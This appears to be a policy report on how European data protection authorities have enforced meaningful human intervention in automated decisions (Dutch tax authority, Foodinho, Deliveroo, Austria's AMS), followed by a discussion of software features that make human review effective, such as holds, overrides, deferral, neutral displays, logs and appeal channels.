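Nobody appears to have published evidence that guidance from the EDPS, the AP or the ICO has changed how a product lets people intervene. The EDPS checklist is seven months old and the ICO's guidance is unfinished, so it is early to expect evidence of their effects, but the AP's final text has been available for more than sixteen months.

The closest evidence concerns earlier Dutch advice. In October 2024, the AP set out safeguards for public bodies that use software to select people for checks, including meaningful human intervention before the selection has consequences. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) examined how far public service organisations had put these safeguards in place. The researchers sent a survey to 86 organisations,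 36 of which completed it, and held group discussions with eleven.

Some organisations were still working out which selection tools they used. Large bodies seemed to have enough specialist knowledge, except on discrimination, but the organisations as a whole did not. Many thought that being selected had no effect on how staff later judged a person's file. The experiments on anchoring give reason to doubt this, since a score can influence people who believe they have ignored it. Drouen and colleagues did not test the belief by observing the tools in use, and they call their findings indicative because the response was low.

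The ICO expects its guidance to be fully responsible for any improvement in legal certainty, but to contribute little to reducing harm, because that depends mainly on how organisations apply the law. It plans to monitor the guidance's effects after publication as part of a wider review of its AI strategy. Unless the ICO assesses the guidance separately, it will be hard to tell whether the guidance helped improve a product.

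Direct scrutiny has at least produced promises from developers. In October 2026, while the ICO was examining the risks of general-purpose AI models and agents, ten leading AI developers committed to improving their data protection practices (Burt, 2026, *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*). Those commitments came from the examination of the companies, not from the guidance on automated decisions.

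## What has happened when authorities investigated or gave orders?

An authority that investigates an organisation can ask for evidence and set a deadline, whereas guidance leaves the organisation to act on its own. The AP has supervised the Dutch tax authority closely in this way since 2024 and has published key letters from the case. The tax authority uses software to pick out the tax returns and applications that an employee should check by hand. The AP had already fined it €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of people suspected of fraud.

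### The advice of October 2024

In April 2024, the state secretary for taxation asked the AP whether this software needed its own legislation. The government's lawyers had just advised that such selection probably fell under Article 22. The AP replied on 10 October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which allowed selection without special legislation if certain conditions were met, including meaningful human intervention before any significant consequences.

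The AP read "decision" broadly, as any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual. Sending a return to an employee is such a choice, and so is letting it through. A tool that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99% as low-risk.

The AP thought a light, routine check was not normally significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It was more concerned about effects that last, recur or spread to other settings. In a 2023 Amsterdam court case, software selected a woman's tax return for a check partly because the tax authority had corrected an earlier one. She had also claimed high care costs for her income. If one correction makes the next check more likely, a chronically ill person could face checks year after year, even if a careful official handles each one.

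The timing of the intervention therefore matters as much as its quality. An official who checks a flagged return can still prevent a wrong assessment. But if the software passes the flag to another agency before the official opens the file, some of the harm may already have happened. The AP considers such automatic sharing unlawful without specific legislation.

The advice was about the law. The AP had not done its own investigation and did not say whether the tax authority was breaking any rules.

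### More than 100 selection tools

On 6 March 2025, the AP asked the tax authority for information about its tools. The answers arrived six weeks later and appear in the AP's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025).

The AP counted more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from 1994 or 1995. For over 15% of them, the tax authority did not know when it had started using them. Only a small number had criteria or weightings developed with machine learning, and many were simply sets of rules.

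The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. It did not know about a few others. A lack of human intervention is not always unlawful, because some selections have no significant consequences. The larger figure shows only that the tax authority believed a person was involved, and the AP told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful.

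Other answers suggest this would be hard to establish. The criteria for 40% of the tools came from general experience, and nobody had recorded the source for almost 15%. An official can hardly judge whether a tool was right to flag a return if nobody wrote down why the rule exists. The tax authority had carried out a DPIA of the surrounding process for fewer than 10% of the tools, and for more than 80% it had neither done one nor reported a plan to.

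### The demand for a plan

The AP's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter of 8 August, urgently requested a plan by 1 December for testing every tool against the law. The request did not have the legal force of an order under the GDPR.

The letter's annex applied the AP's July guidance on human intervention to tax officials, who had to be able to consider anything a taxpayer could add.

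If the intervention fell short of the guidance, the tax authority had to change the information, training or working process. If meaningful intervention was still missing after that, it had to work out whether the tool needed a specific law.

The two sides also disagreed about terminology. The tax authority preferred to call human review before a decision a "meaningful human contribution", to distinguish it from the review a person can request afterwards. The AP used "meaningful human intervention" for both. It warned that the tax authority could not justify profiling just by having someone intervene after the decision.

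The plan arrived on time. Under it, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise would test each tool and the process around it. The tax authority aimed to finish testing the tools that posed the greatest risks to individuals and small businesses by 31 December 2026, and would repair any defects after that. The AP called the plan a "solid basis" in its assessment of 23 February, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), but said that success would depend on how the tax authority carried it out.

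### Ten action points and a disputed definition

The annex to the assessment, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, listed ten action points for the tax authority. They asked for:

- a detailed schedule by mid-April, with monthly updates until then and notice of later changes (points 1 to 3);
- news of any update to the list of tools (point 4);
- an explanation of which tools had priority, followed by monthly updates (points 5 and 6);
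- the framework for testing the tools by the end of February, and later the manuals for using it (points 7 to 9);
- information about staffing (point 10).

All ten action points therefore concern documents and information, and none requires a change to a tool, a screen or an official's workload. That is understandable, because nobody yet knew which tools were defective, but the tax authority could complete all ten without improving any reviews.

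The AP also wanted monthly reports on which tools the tax authority had tested, what it had found and what it would change. The AP planned its own follow-up checks, whose depth would depend on the risk. If a test revealed a serious defect, such as clear discrimination, the tax authority had to report it at once and limit the damage, for example by switching off a single selection rule or, as a last resort, the whole tool.

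The plan had defined human intervention as meaningful mainly if the official could adequately judge whether a particular selection was justified. In its most useful comment for designers, the AP objected that this definition relied too heavily on judgement and neglected how the intervention was organised. It said officials also needed training, all the relevant data and the ability to change an automated decision during a manual check.

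The plan's wording closely follows a sentence in the AP's 2024 advice. That advice added that the official must understand how the software works, and that one purpose of intervention is to be able to change the consequences. The tax authority's definition seems to have kept the part about judgement and left out much of the rest. An official could then meet the definition by recognising a wrong selection, even if the software gave her no way to correct its effects.

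The AP saw the definition early, so it could object before the tax authority had tested most of its tools. It asked to discuss the matter again at the next progress meeting, but did not make the correction one of the ten action points.

If the work fell behind, the AP would first talk to the tax authority and could then issue an instruction or order. It would consider heavier measures if that failed.

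### Where the case stood in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the state secretary sent parliament the AP's report on the period from 2024 to mid-2026, with a covering letter, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the tax authority failed to meet the requirements on ten of the twelve subjects the AP examined. The tax authority still could not show that human intervention was meaningful.

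*Eerenberg laat de Belastingdienst jouw gegevens nog jaren onvoldoende beschermen* (2026), a hostile article on the news site Dagelijksestandaard.nl, quotes the letter and gives more detail. By the middle of the year, the tax authority had tested only a small number of its roughly 100 tools. It had not yet checked every tool for meaningful human intervention where the law required it. It planned to test 40 tools in 2026 and the rest in 2027.

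The state secretary wrote that the tests so far had given no reason to change or stop any tool. The first tools may have been sound, or the tests may have been too easy. The AP's follow-up checks could help show which is true, particularly if its staff watched officials handle flagged returns. The 31 December deadline for the riskiest tools has not yet passed.

Some of the delay was over whether the tax authority could legally use sensitive data to test for discrimination. For example, it may need to know people's ethnic origin to see whether a tool selects people of one origin too often. The AP had expected to advise on this in late 2025. In September 2026, Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the AP would allow the use of such data in exceptional cases.

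Two years of supervision have produced an inventory, a testing framework and a better definition of human intervention. These are real gains for a tax authority that did not know how old some of its tools were. But the public record does not yet show that it has rebuilt any selection tool or review process as a result.

### Do other Dutch public bodies meet the conditions?

The October 2024 advice also mattered to other public bodies that select people for checks. In a government-funded study, Drouen and colleagues examined how far these bodies met the AP's conditions. A network of public service organisations commissioned the study, and staff from several of its members sat on the steering committee.

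The study's design limited its findings. The researchers dropped the draft questionnaire's section on specific tools and covered those questions in group discussions instead.

| The AP's condition | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Examine the risk of discrimination in advance | Organisations had not explicitly considered it when developing and managing tools |
| Check for discrimination periodically | All those interviewed did some periodic review, but sometimes only of whether the tool worked technically |
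| Allow significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention | Many saw no link between being selected and how staff then assessed the file |
| Avoid other significant effects | No sign that organisations automatically stored or shared results, but older tools might select the same people repeatedly |
| Make the selection known to the person | Decisions did not mention that risk selection had played a role |

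The last finding comes from the interior ministry's account of the study, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that the findings could not be generalised to all public services, but concluded that in the practices studied, meaningful human intervention "always" took place between selection and decision.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The organisations said that an employee always handled the file before anyone took a decision with legal effects. This establishes that a person was present, but not that the employee had enough time, understood the tool or could resist its suggestion. The ministry made the same inference that the AP had warned the tax authority against.

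The study therefore does not show that other bodies meet the condition on human intervention, and it suggests that many do not yet meet the conditions on discrimination. The ministry has promised to turn its guidance on algorithms into a framework that auditors can use. It will also commission research into when risk selection would benefit from its own legal basis. It wants public bodies to report on their progress through existing channels, but has not set a deadline for meeting the AP's conditions.

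### Hiring tools in the United Kingdom

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO looked into how 30 employers used automated recruitment tools and found a similar gap between description and practice. Most of the employers thought of their tools as decision support, but the tools were in effect making some decisions, such as rejecting candidates marked "red".

This should make other authorities cautious about questionnaires. If British employers could mistake an automated rejection for a human decision, the Dutch tax authority's figure of three-quarters may be too high for the same reason. An authority would learn more by asking for a sample of rejected candidates, with records of which files the manager opened and for how long.

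British law now allows such an employer to keep its automated rejections and offer the safeguards instead. An employer that does this will usually have to change its rejection email as well as its software, because candidates need to know what happened and how to object.

In 2023 and 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for recruitment, with their agreement. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. Many dealt with fairness and excessive data collection rather than human intervention, but the audits show that an authority can take its concerns directly to developers.

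A company that accepts a recommendation has promised to act on it, but may not have done so yet. In its November 2024 report on the audits, the ICO did not identify which company had received which recommendation, so a bank or employer choosing a product could not use the report to check whether a particular vendor had fixed a fault.

### Fines against delivery platforms in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, combined fines with orders. Its decision of 10 June 2021 against Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, concerned almost 19,000 riders. Foodinho's software scored each rider based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Riders with higher scores could book working hours first, so a low score could reduce a rider's income.

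Besides the missing safeguards, the Garante found a breach of Article 25, on data protection by design. Along with the €2.6 million fine, it ordered the company to let riders obtain human intervention, express their views and contest decisions. The company also had to check regularly that the algorithms' results were accurate and prevent improper or discriminatory use of the feedback. It had 60 days to begin the corrections and another 90 to finish the work on the algorithms.

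The order to Foodinho was more demanding than anything the AP has required of the Dutch tax authority, because it set a deadline for actual changes. But it did not specify how human intervention should work, so Foodinho could decide who would review a score, what that person would see, and whether a rider would get back the hours lost in the meantime.

The fine also led to litigation. A Milan court annulled it as excessive, and in September 2023 Italy's highest court overturned that judgment.

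The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the company's system automatically sent him a message that his account had been deactivated for breaking its terms. In a decision of 13 November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho a further €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that riders lacked the required safeguards, including human intervention, when software scored them and assigned orders.

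The second decision is strong evidence that the fine and deadline in the first had not been enough to secure human intervention. The same safeguard was still missing more than three years after the first order and about three years after the deadline for the corrections. The software may have changed in the meantime, and the company may have corrected other faults.

In July 2021, the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million in a similar case involving about 8,000 riders. It again found too little transparency and no proper way to obtain human intervention, and ordered corrections. Deliveroo had already dropped the system that gave some riders earlier access to working hours, replacing it in November 2020 with one that let riders log in freely.

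Removing an automated decision can protect people as effectively as adding a human reviewer, and at lower cost. At Deliveroo, this solved only part of the problem because software continued to assign orders. Deliveroo also made the change before the Garante's decision, while facing litigation over the system in Bologna, so it is hard to attribute the change to that decision.

### A fine over unexplained credit refusals in Hamburg

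Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 in a case similar to the refused loan example. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications even though they had good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain adequately.

The fine was for failing to inform people and answer their requests, not for having no reviewer. In practice, those failures can also make human review less effective. A customer who does not know that the software misread her income cannot tell the reviewer what to correct, and an employee who cannot get the reasons from the system will struggle to help her.

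The authority took the bank's cooperation into account when it set the fine. It did not name the bank, which may have made cooperation easier but prevents customers and researchers from checking whether the bank explains its next refusal better. Other banks learned that vague answers can lead to a fine, but not what a good answer would have contained.

### The dispute over Austria's employment service

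Austria's data protection authority imposed a ban instead of a fine. The country's public employment service, the AMS, had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would influence what support they received. Counsellors were to make the final decision, much as clerks did in Poland.

In August 2020, the authority banned the system with effect from January 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce it nationwide. The authority doubted that counsellors would always examine the results independently, and thought the system lacked the necessary legal basis. The AMS replied that its counsellors remained responsible. In December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court agreed with the AMS and lifted the ban.

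The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It reasoned that calculating a jobseeker's chances could itself be an automated decision if the result largely determined what the counsellor did. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine more closely how much influence the calculation would have.

The experiments on automation bias and anchoring address this question. Neither a rule that counsellors decide nor their job descriptions can answer it. A pilot could help by giving counsellors some deliberately wrong estimates and recording how often they depart from those estimates.

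The ban came before the national launch, so it could protect jobseekers from a flawed system without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. But it did not require the AMS to build better human intervention. The litigation was about whether the system was lawful at all, and an organisation has little reason to redesign a system it may never be allowed to use.

### Comparing supervised dialogue with fines

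The cases differ too much to serve as a fair experiment. The Dutch tax authority is a public body with over 100 tools, while Foodinho is a private company that earned money with its system. Still, the cases show how close each data protection authority came to turning its demand into a change that outsiders can verify.

| Case | What the authority required | What the organisation promised or did | Publicly verifiable change to human intervention |
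|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tax authority | A plan, monthly reports and tests of every tool | Tests by the end of 2027, with repairs where needed | None so far |
| British recruitment vendors | Almost 300 recommendations | Accepted all of them fully or in part | None attributable to a named product |
| Foodinho | Safeguards and algorithm checks within 150 days | Contested the fine in court | The Garante found the safeguards missing again in 2024 |
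| Deliveroo Italy | Safeguards and algorithm checks | Had already replaced its booking system | One automated decision removed before the order |
| Hamburg financial company | Payment of a fine for poor explanations | Cooperated with the authority | None that outsiders can check, as the company is unnamed |
| Austrian employment service | No use of the system from January 2021 | Challenged the ban | None, as the dispute was about whether it could use the system |

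Fines have not reliably worked faster than dialogue. The Garante gave Foodinho 150 days to add the safeguards, but they were still missing more than three years later. The AP's dialogue has taken just over two years since the advice, and the tax authority will need at least another year to finish testing. A ban is fastest because it can stop an automated decision on a fixed date, but a court can lift it just as quickly.

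Authorities have made more detailed demands in dialogue than in orders. The AP could read the tax authority's definition, see what was missing and explain that an official must be able to change the result. The Garante cited the right to human intervention in its orders but left the design to the company. An authority that issues a fine can be more specific by attaching an order that describes the result it wants. The Garante could have ordered Foodinho to show, with real cases, that an employee had restored a rider's wrongly lowered score and access to working hours.

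The weakness of dialogue is that it can go on without any such result. An organisation that reports on time appears cooperative, and the authority may be reluctant to punish it for defects it discloses honestly. The AP has tried to avoid this by threatening heavier enforcement if the work falls behind. After the November report, the threat will be credible only if the AP sets a date by which specific tools must have working human intervention.

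Fines also affect public bodies and companies differently. If the AP fines the tax authority, the state pays money to itself, and taxpayers bear any lasting cost. The tax authority had already received several fines before the November report found it failing on ten subjects. A private company does lose money, though Foodinho's experience suggests a few million euros may not be enough to change a platform whose business depends on the system.

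The work required of the authority is harder to compare, because it consists mainly of staff time. In the Dutch case, the AP has to read monthly reports, hold progress meetings and check the tests for as many as 100 tools. If checking each tool took one employee two days, the checks alone would take up to 200 working days, or most of a year. An authority could not give every bank and employer the same attention.

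A fine also requires a thorough investigation, and the authority may then have to defend it through several courts. But other companies can read the decision and act on it before anyone investigates them. This works only if the authority explains in its decision what was wrong with the human intervention and what would have been acceptable. Engineers at the other companies would then also know what to build.

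## Which technical features let a person intervene?

A loan officer can correct a refusal only if the bank's software keeps it from taking effect while he reads the file, shows him enough information to question the score, and sends his decision to every other system that relies on it. Most of these features are ordinary software, but the officer may still be unable to help applicants even when a product has all of them.

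### Holding an output until review

A hold can be as simple as a status field that marks the model's output as a proposal. No letter, payment or message to another organisation goes out until an officer releases it.

The hold has to cover every consequence of the output. The EDPS points out that a system for selecting people to arrest and search can harm them even if an officer later assesses the case and lets them go. A bank's hold is likewise incomplete if it delays the refusal letter but lets the refusal reach a credit agency overnight.

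Holds also fail when developers add exceptions to keep work moving. A timer might release anything that nobody has opened within 24 hours, so on a busy day most refusals go out unread. A "release all" button lets an officer confirm forty refusals with one click.

Delaying a decision for human review can hurt people too. If software recommends stopping someone's benefit, the office can keep paying until an official decides, but a loan applicant gets no money while she waits. The bank could shorten the queue by holding only refusals for review, but then nobody would check whether approved borrowers can afford their loans.

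### Override, pause and correction of data

An override replaces the outcome in one case, a pause stops the system from issuing further decisions, and a correction changes the data behind an outcome. The officer who discovers that the applicant's recorded income covers only two weeks needs to correct the income as well as override the refusal. If he only overrides the refusal, the wrong income stays on file and may count against her when she next asks for an overdraft. If he can only correct the income and rerun the model, she may still score below 600 because she has just changed jobs.

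In its draft guidance, the AP therefore asks whether the interface lets assessors correct data, add to it and request more. But an officer who can edit the income could also raise it gradually until the score passes 600, much as some Polish clerks nudged jobseekers towards answers that produced a better profile. The software should record the old figure, the new one, who changed it and the document that supports the change.

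According to the EDPS, many systems give automation priority over manual input, and their controls can be slow or unclear when an operator needs them. Its example is the Polish profiling software, which presented its results in ways that made their accuracy hard for clerks to judge. The EDPS also describes the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots who had received too little information and training struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. A loan officer has more time than a pilot, but may also give up on an override that takes several menus to reach.

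The EDPS checklist calls for override buttons that are easy to reach, usability tests with representative operators, and measurements of how quickly operators react. Designers should also make overriding as easy as confirming. If the software requires a written reason for an override, it could require one for a confirmation too.

When a system is paused, there must be another way to make its decisions. If the bank stops its scoring system and has nobody to decide applications by hand, managers will soon want to restart it, even if nobody has found the fault. A narrower pause is easier to maintain. The bank could stop automated refusals only for people with less than a month's pay on file and let its other automated decisions continue.

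### Deferral of uncertain cases

With deferral, the system decides the cases it can handle and passes the others to a person. The EDPS warns that this has to be programmed, because a system can otherwise register high uncertainty and still issue a decision. Its example is welfare software that should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared.

A simple rule can defer a case to a person when data is missing or conflicting. Another common trigger is the confidence score, which estimates how likely the model's output is to be correct. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The bank can check calibration against earlier loans, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

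Deferring cases based on confidence alone would probably not have helped the refused applicant. Suppose the bank treats scores close to the cut-off as uncertain and defers everything between 580 and 620. Her score of 540 is well outside that range because the model treated two weeks of pay as a full month's income. A rule that defers every file with less than a full month's pay would have caught the problem.

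The bank could also run each application through a second, separately built model and refer the case to a person when the two disagree. This works less well if both models were trained on the same records, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

The following example uses invented figures. A bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and its model gets 400 of them wrong. The software sends the 2,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores to reviewers, and these contain 240 of the errors. The reviewers correct 120 of those errors but reverse 35 correct outputs.

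| | Applications | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 2,000 | 240 | 240 − 120 + 35 = 155 |
| Decided by the model alone | 8,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 315 |

Deferral is a useful way to choose files for review, since 2,000 applications chosen at random would have contained only about 80 errors. The total number of wrong decisions falls by 85. But 160 errors are in files that nobody opens before the decision takes effect, so even perfect reviewers would not have corrected them.

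Reviewing every application can leave more wrong decisions than reviewing only some. In the example, reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly reverse about 2% of the sound outputs. At the same rates on all 10,000 applications, they would correct 200 errors and create about 191 new ones. The bank would end up with 391 wrong decisions instead of 315, for five times the work. Real reviewers' rates would change with the mix of cases, but when most outputs are right, even a low rate of wrong reversals can cancel out much of the benefit of review.

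Review on request is the remaining safeguard for the 160 unseen errors. It can help applicants who object to a wrongful refusal, but it will rarely uncover loans that were wrongly granted.

Deferral can also leave applicants who received a wrong decision without a right to human intervention. If the bank relies on contract or consent, people whom the model refused without human review have that right. The other 2,000 applicants do not if the bank's review of their cases is meaningful, although 155 of them received a wrong decision and a reviewer caused 35 of those errors. The bank can still let them request intervention by opening its request channel to everyone.

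### What the reviewer sees first

Software can hide the score until the officer has read the documents and recorded a provisional decision. It then reveals the score, and if the score conflicts with the decision, the officer reconsiders or passes the file to a colleague. The EDPS suggests this order for tasks that aren't urgent and gives the example of AI-assisted radiology, where some workflows encourage doctors to make their own judgement before they receive the system's recommendation. The AP calls the method "cognitive forcing" and proposes using it to test whether assessors have enough room for their own judgement.

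*Beyond AI advice*, which used independent decisions and a tiebreaker, gives some support to keeping the two judgements apart. A bank that adopts independent decisions without the tiebreaker may gain less. If the officer can revise his decision after seeing the score, the score can still sway him. He may also type "refuse" without reading anything, just to unlock the score. The software can at least record his provisional decision and whether he changed it.

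The AP describes another way to keep a person's judgement separate, at a delivery service that handles complaints about its couriers. The algorithm evaluates the customer's rating, while the assessor evaluates whether the complaint is specific and serious, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier. The assessor can't simply agree with the algorithm, because he has a different question to answer. The company decides only after both evaluations.

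Information other than a score can also bias an assessor if it appears first on the screen. A label such as "potential fraudster" affects how the assessor reads everything after it. The order of a list can matter too. The AP notes that if software sorts people alphabetically by place, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. Sorting by deadline or at random would avoid this.

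### Neutral colours and scores in context

A red risk score can suggest that someone has committed fraud when the system has only found an unusual pattern. The AP prefers a more neutral display, and the EDPS warns that colours can lead operators to accept an output too quickly. The British manager who rejected "red" job candidates after a glance used this kind of screen. A bank could instead show the score in the same black type as the applicant's income.

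Assessors also need context for the numbers they see. A risk score of 0.5, the AP's example, means little to someone who doesn't know where it came from or how it compares with other scores. A score of 540 is easier to weigh if the screen adds that, say, 18 out of 100 earlier borrowers with similar scores missed payments. The officer can then look for signs of whether this applicant is more like the 18 who missed payments or the 82 who didn't.

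An algorithm may use thousands of data points, far more than a person can take in, so someone has to choose which to show. Showing too little forces people to work out the rest under pressure. The AP cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The warship's crew had to compare readings by hand and do calculations in their heads or on scrap paper.

Designers can also hide information from reviewers. The EDPS checklist recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish authority (AEPD), suggests anonymising some of the information given to a person who must sign a decision, to avoid bias. For example, hiding an applicant's name prevents it from influencing the officer. But masking can also hide the reason for an exception, such as an illness that explains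 a gap in someone's earnings, so the officer should be able to request the hidden data and record why he needed it.

The AP suggests varying how the software presents its results to keep reviewers from slipping into routine. The software might name a risk of theft, burglary or vandalism instead of giving one general score. It might also mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that an assessor can't assume that every file in the queue is suspicious. The AP warns that a different presentation could also change the decision. Two applicants with identical files might then receive different answers because the software presented their results differently.

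A new design can also change reviewers' behaviour without improving their judgement, as the four interfaces in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did.

### Confidence scores on the screen

Besides using confidence to sort cases, software can show it to the reviewer, as the EDPS checklist recommends. The reviewer can then spend more time on doubtful outputs. Such cues raised the scores of the 72 doctors in the trial described earlier. The gain could come from rejecting more bad advice, accepting more good advice, or both.

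A high confidence score can do harm when the model is wrong. An officer who sees "97% confident" beside the refusal has less reason to open the payslip, where the error is. A low score gives him reason to be careful but no better answer, and he may still adopt the model's wrong one, as people often did in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. For files the system has deferred, the bank might therefore do better to hide the model's answer until the officer has entered his own.

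The EDPS checklist also includes a formal procedure for settling disagreements between a reviewer and a system that is highly confident in its output, with escalation to senior management where necessary. This ensures that difficult cases are properly considered. But if officers have to meet senior managers only when they disagree with the system, they have a reason to agree with it. The bank could avoid this by letting the officer's decision stand unless a colleague who has not seen the score reaches a different one.

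### Explanations and interpretable models

An explanation can help the officer by showing which data mattered most. For complex models, developers use methods that examine only the model's inputs and outputs. SHAP takes the difference between this applicant's score and an average score, and divides it among her income, rent, debts and other data. LIME makes small changes to the data and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, for example that she would have reached 600 with €400 more income a month.

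All three could correctly attribute the refusal in her case to the low income figure the model used and still leave the error in place. The officer finds out that the figure is wrong only if he compares it with the payslip. A useful screen would therefore show the source document next to each of the main reasons.

The EDPS also cautions that explanation methods tend to clarify how a model handles routine cases but may not reveal when it can't handle a case, which is when a reviewer is needed most. A coherent explanation can even make a flawed model look sound.

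Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. The EDPS cites 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive such as money. It also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that explanations can increase over-reliance. The more recent review of medical education mentioned earlier found no consistent reduction in automation bias. An authority should therefore not accept "we provide explanations" as evidence that reviewers correct errors.

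A bank can also choose a model that people can read directly. In a decision tree, the officer can follow each branch to the result. In a points-based scorecard, he might see that the applicant lost 70 points for "less than three months in current job", and could ask whether she had moved to a better-paid post. Many scholars recommend such models for high-stakes decisions, according to the EDPS. More complex models are often more accurate, but how much more depends on the task. The bank can measure the difference on its own past loans before it gives up a model its officers understand.

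Simple models can fail too. A scorecard with 200 lines is hard to check in practice, and a short one can contain a bad rule. A bad rule is easier to find in a readable model, but someone still has to review the model.

### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed and reversed

If the applicant objects in March to a refusal from January, the reviewer needs the system as it was in January. The log should contain the input data, the version of the model, the cut-off, the score, the reasons shown to the officer, and anything the officer changed. It should also list every letter and message that followed, because the bank can't reverse consequences it has lost track of.

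The EDPS checklist calls for clear evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds. For AI agents, the AEPD also wants mechanisms that can repeat a decision. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the log also has to record settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The bank can then enter the same values again and test what happens.

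Logs don't help a reviewer understand a decision if they contain only the outcome, or if a vendor has replaced the model and deleted the old version. They also don't help if the software looks up the applicant's current credit record instead of keeping the one it used. If the credit agency has corrected the record since the refusal, the reviewer sees the corrected version and can't tell why the system refused the applicant.

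A complete log is a large collection of personal data. The AEPD warns that systems may keep data for too long and that an employer could use logs to build detailed profiles of its staff. The bank needs to set a retention period that gives applicants enough time to object, and to limit who can read the entries about individual officers. An authority that demands better logs should expect to discuss retention and access.

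### Contestability by design

Features added one at a time can leave gaps. A bank might log every score but give applicants no way to use the log. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) proposes "contestability by design" to prevent such gaps. Almada finds it unclear whether the legal right to human intervention covers only decisions made without human involvement or all decisions that automated processing effectively shapes. He adds that people often lack the information they need to use the right, and that the intervention can introduce its own biases.

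Almada concludes that the means to contest a decision must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. For the loan software, this would mean asking, before anyone chooses the training data, how an applicant could challenge a refusal.

Design researchers have since turned the idea into a framework with five features and six development practices. One feature is built-in safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, such as the second model that flags disagreements. Users should also have interactive control over the system's decisions. The system should provide explanations of its behaviour, including the organisation's rules and the justification for the decision. Applicants need a way to request human review, and outsiders need tools to examine the system as a whole.

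The practices begin before development, when the organisation anticipates harm and makes contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. During development, people the system will affect can dispute choices about data and modelling, and developers test the system with them. After launch, the organisation monitors results and learns from appeals. It trains staff and users at every stage, and lets third parties such as regulators or civil society groups inspect the system.

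The framework is more useful for identifying possible features than for showing that they work, because it draws on a small number of academic papers, many of which propose measures without testing them in practice. Involving affected people is also difficult, since a bank can't consult every future applicant and one meeting with a consumer group could easily become a formality. But the acceptance condition lets an authority ask the bank for the test in which someone contested a decision before launch, and for the result.

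### The software for review on request

Applicants need to be able to find out how to request a review. The refusal should contain a link that opens the applicant's case directly, with space to explain what is wrong and upload documents. If the form offers only preset reasons, she may be unable to report a change such as a new job. Some people will need to telephone or have an adviser act for them, so the software should accept requests from representatives. The EDPS checklist includes accessible and user-friendly appeal mechanisms.

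The channel fails if requests for human intervention end up in the general customer service inbox, or if a chatbot answers them by restating the refusal. Software can sort requests and ask for missing documents, but a person has to consider the applicant's argument. The applicant should also receive a reference number and a date by which to expect an answer.

The reviewer needs a case file that combines the log of the original decision with the new evidence the applicant submits through the channel. The earlier refusal can anchor the reviewer, just as the score can, so the order of information matters here too. The file might open with her new employment contract and show the old score only after the reviewer has read it. He must also be able to ask her questions and record how he dealt with each of her points, so that her submission gets an answer.

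When a reviewer changes an outcome, the system must also reverse the consequences of the original decision. If the reviewer approves the loan, the software should correct the income at its source, withdraw the refusal from the bank's records, and notify everyone who received it. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires controllers to tell recipients about corrected data unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The applicant should also get the interest rate that was available when she first applied.

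Some losses can't be undone. If she needed the money for a deposit on a flat, someone else may have taken the flat. The rider who lost a week of work because his score was wrongly lowered can't work that week again, though the platform can pay him for it. Where the software can't restore what someone lost, it should alert a person who can decide on compensation.

Successful requests also help the bank find errors that nobody has complained about. If ten applicants win their cases because the system misread the first pay from a new job, the bank can search its logs for other refusals with the same pattern. In the invented example, this might uncover some of the 160 unseen errors without each applicant having to object. The EDPS recommends feeding people's reports back into the system and telling them what changed as a result.

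### AI agents and linked actions

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as reading email, searching databases and sending messages. A scoring model produces one output that an officer can hold, whereas a loan agent might read the applicant's payslip, request a credit report, work out what she can afford, write the refusal, send it and update three databases.

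Mistakes in such a chain build on each other. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 18% of cases contain at least one error. An officer who reviews only the final letter sees a well-written refusal that follows logically from an incorrect income figure. The AEPD therefore suggests evaluating partial decisions at the points where errors could compound.

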